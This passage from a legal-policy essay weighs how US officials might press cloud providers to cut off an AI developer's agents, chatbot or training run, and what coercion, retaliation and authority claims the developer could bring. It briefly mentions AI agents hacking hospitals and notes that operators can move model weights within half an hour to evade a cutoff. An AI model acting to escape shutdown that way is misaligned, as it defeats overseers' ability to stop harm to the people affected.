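Bambauer's test of threat, authority and power fits the call well, and under it the call looks like coercion. The official has implied a threat and has the power to delay the licence, but presumably has no authority to make it depend on which customers the provider keeps.

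However, coercion violates the First Amendment only if it targets speech, and breaking into a hospital's computers isn't speech. For the agents, the developer would have to argue instead that the official had no legal power to demand a cutoff, and a court might refuse to review the demand on the ground that a telephone call isn't final agency action. The developer has a better First Amendment claim over the chatbot, provided the court accepts that the chatbot's answers are speech. Its claim over the training run is poor unless the official was retaliating for the chief executive's testimony. Retaliation could give the developer a strong claim over every workload except the agents.

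The developer would also have to show that the threat caused the cutoff, and the logs gave the provider an independent reason for it. The breadth of the cutoff could help the developer, because the attacks explain why the provider suspended the agents' machines but not why it stopped a training run that had nothing to do with hospitals. The provider might answer that on Saturday night it could not tell which machines were safe. That would be believable for a day or two, but much less so if the training run were still down the following Friday.

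None of this matters if the developer never hears about the licence, and the provider's notice could mention only a security risk and still be true. The provider could itself complain about the threat, but it is unlikely to sue a department that is still deciding on its licence.

### An official who makes a public demand

In the third version, the head of the department posts that the developer is "reckless", that its chief executive misled Congress, and that every American cloud provider must stop hosting it immediately. The post cites no statute, and none gives the department that power.

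The provider would probably suspend the attacking machines, since it can confirm the attacks itself. It would act more slowly on the rest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude after Hegseth's post, and a large provider would likely wait to see whether formal paperwork followed. A smaller host with one big government contract might give in within days. A public post also alerts whoever is running the agents and gives the developer time to move its data.

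This is the developer's strongest case. The developer has a dated post in which the official names the company, attacks its speech and claims to bind other companies. It could sue the department even if every provider ignored the demand, because the post could still frighten off customers and investors. If the official had mentioned only the hospitals, the retaliation claim would be much weaker, but the developer could still argue that the department had no authority to give the order.

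Even a good legal claim would not bring the developer quick relief. Anthropic waited 27 days for its preliminary injunction against Hegseth's boycott. If the provider complied during a similar wait, the developer could lose about a month of training.

### An official who issues a formal order

An official with evidence of hacking might ask a prosecutor to seek a warrant for the attacking machines. A judge can approve one at night and the provider would obey it, so the machines could be offline in a few hours. If the warrant covered only those machines, the developer would have few grounds to challenge it.

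Stopping the chatbot or the training run by order would be harder, because no US statute clearly covers it. Export law concerns what goes to foreigners, and sanctions law requires some foreign connection. Harvard Law Review describes a "checkerboard of authority" in which neither regime squarely supports an order like the one on Fable 5. Sanctions law reaches some cloud services, but it also bars controls on "informational materials". A planned export category for model weights might have helped, but in May 2025 the government withdrew the rule that would have created it.

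Companies tend to obey first, whatever the legal basis. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. Other accounts tie that deadline to a telephone call earlier the same day.

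A formal order gives more people grounds to sue. The developer can argue that the order exceeds the statute or, if it covers the chatbot, restricts speech. The provider can sue if the order is addressed to it, and customers may be able to sue too. According to MLex, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the model and its answers are informational materials. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) adds that some of Legion's software staff are Canadians working in Canada. The letter applied directly to them, so Legion has stronger standing than a customer with only American users.

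Anyone who sues should do so quickly, because delay can be grounds for refusing an injunction. Legion filed 11 days after the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". xAI waited almost three months to challenge a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in pictures, and a federal judge refused it an injunction because of the delay, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the law restricted speech. Techdirt argues that losing First Amendment rights is irreparable even when the plaintiff is slow to sue, but the government could still use a developer's delay to argue that the harm was not irreparable.

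The times below are rough estimates for a large provider on standard terms.

| Version | Provider's likely response | Time to cutoff | Main claims | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares evidence only | Checks its records, then suspends the agents' machines | An hour or two | Developer against provider, for breach of contract; against official, under the First Amendment | Weak |
| Asks for a cutoff and mentions the licence | Suspends the whole account | Under an hour | Developer against official, for coercion or retaliation | Weak for the agents, fair for the chatbot, poor for the training run unless the motive was retaliation; hard to discover |
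| Publicly demands a cutoff without authority | Suspends the agents' machines and waits on the rest | Days for the rest, if at all | Developer against official and department, for retaliation and lack of authority | Strong |
| Issues a formal order | Obeys | Hours | Developer, provider or customers against the government, for exceeding the statute or restricting speech | Weak against a narrow warrant; fair to good if the order covers the chatbot or training run without clear authority |

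### The case for informal requests in an emergency

The best argument for telephoning the provider is speed. A provider that has seen the evidence can act in minutes, while even a quick warrant takes hours. In that time, an AI agent that has broken into one hospital's network may break into another's.

Officials and providers also know different things. The cybersecurity office hears from many victims, so it can see that the attacks are connected, while the provider knows which of its machines are involved and what else depends on them. A formal order written before the two have spoken could easily name the wrong machines.

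Informal requests can also be narrower than the law that officials would otherwise have to use. An informal request had cut one telecommunications company off from Mythos, whereas the Commerce letter in June took two models away from everyone in the world. If Congress has not written a law that fits the danger, a voluntary request may do less damage than an order under a law that doesn't fit.

### The case against, and some replies

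An informal request comes with no standard for how much danger justifies stopping a workload. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the Fable jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify a withdrawal, and a statute would at least have defined the question. A provider can supply its own standard by judging the evidence when that evidence is something like hospital logs, which it can match against its own records, but it has no good way to check a claim that an unfinished model will be dangerous.

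Calls also leave no reliable record. An official could fix much of this by confirming each request in writing the next day and copying the developer. Some investigations must stay secret longer because the developer's staff might be behind the attacks, but an inspector general or a judge could still receive the record immediately. The JAWBONE Act's portal would capture only some of these requests.

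The most serious objection is that an official who can stop a workload with a call about hospitals can also abuse that power, using a weaker story to target a company that has annoyed the administration. A department could partly reduce this risk by separating the staff who send warnings from those who decide on licences and contracts, but a provider will still know that both work for the same secretary.

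The need for speed also does less to justify threats than it seems to. In the hospital example, the official who only shares evidence gets the agents stopped almost as fast as the one who mentions the licence. A threat adds little when the evidence is good. It matters more when the evidence is weak or the official wants more stopped than the evidence supports, and threats are most worrying in those cases.

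A defender of firmer requests could answer that some providers will not act even on good evidence. A cutoff might lose the provider a customer worth billions, and Anthropic left Fable running when officials asked it to withdraw the model. This is a fair point, but it supports giving some office a narrow emergency power, with a short time limit and quick review by a judge, more than it supports threats about unrelated licences. Officials could declare emergencies too freely, but the developer would know who had stopped its workload and could challenge the reasons.

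### When stopping one provider is not enough

A cutoff does not stop copies of a model from running elsewhere. The weights of a very large model can be moved over a fast connection in about half an hour, so an operator who expects a cutoff could have the agent running somewhere else the same night. If the developer has published the weights, suspending its account stops only its own service, and every other copy keeps running. A public demand is the worst of the four ways in this respect, because the operator learns of the cutoff before any provider has acted.

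If a developer owns its data centre, the official has no cloud provider to call. The official could go to the electricity supplier or the company that services the chips, but those companies would know much less about the workload than a cloud provider would, and would probably be slower to cut anything off. The official would be better off asking the developer or getting a warrant.

Using several providers also helps a developer, though it protects a chatbot better than a training run. The official then has to call more companies and deal with more lawyers, and each call creates another possible witness. The Commerce Department avoided this problem in June by writing directly to Anthropic.

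The First Amendment does not bind foreign officials. If a minister in another country told an American provider that its planning permission for a data centre there depended on dropping the developer, the developer could not use *Vullo* against the minister and would have to rely on that country's law, its contract with the provider, or help from its own government. A provider with data centres in thirty countries could face this kind of pressure from any of their governments.

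A Chinese developer that rents servers in Virginia might have no speech claim of its own if a US official threatened its host. Barrett pointed out in *Moody* that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, and asked what should happen when Americans run a service on the instructions of executives overseas. The developer's American users might have a claim if courts accept the argument in *Garcia* that people have a right to receive what a chatbot writes.
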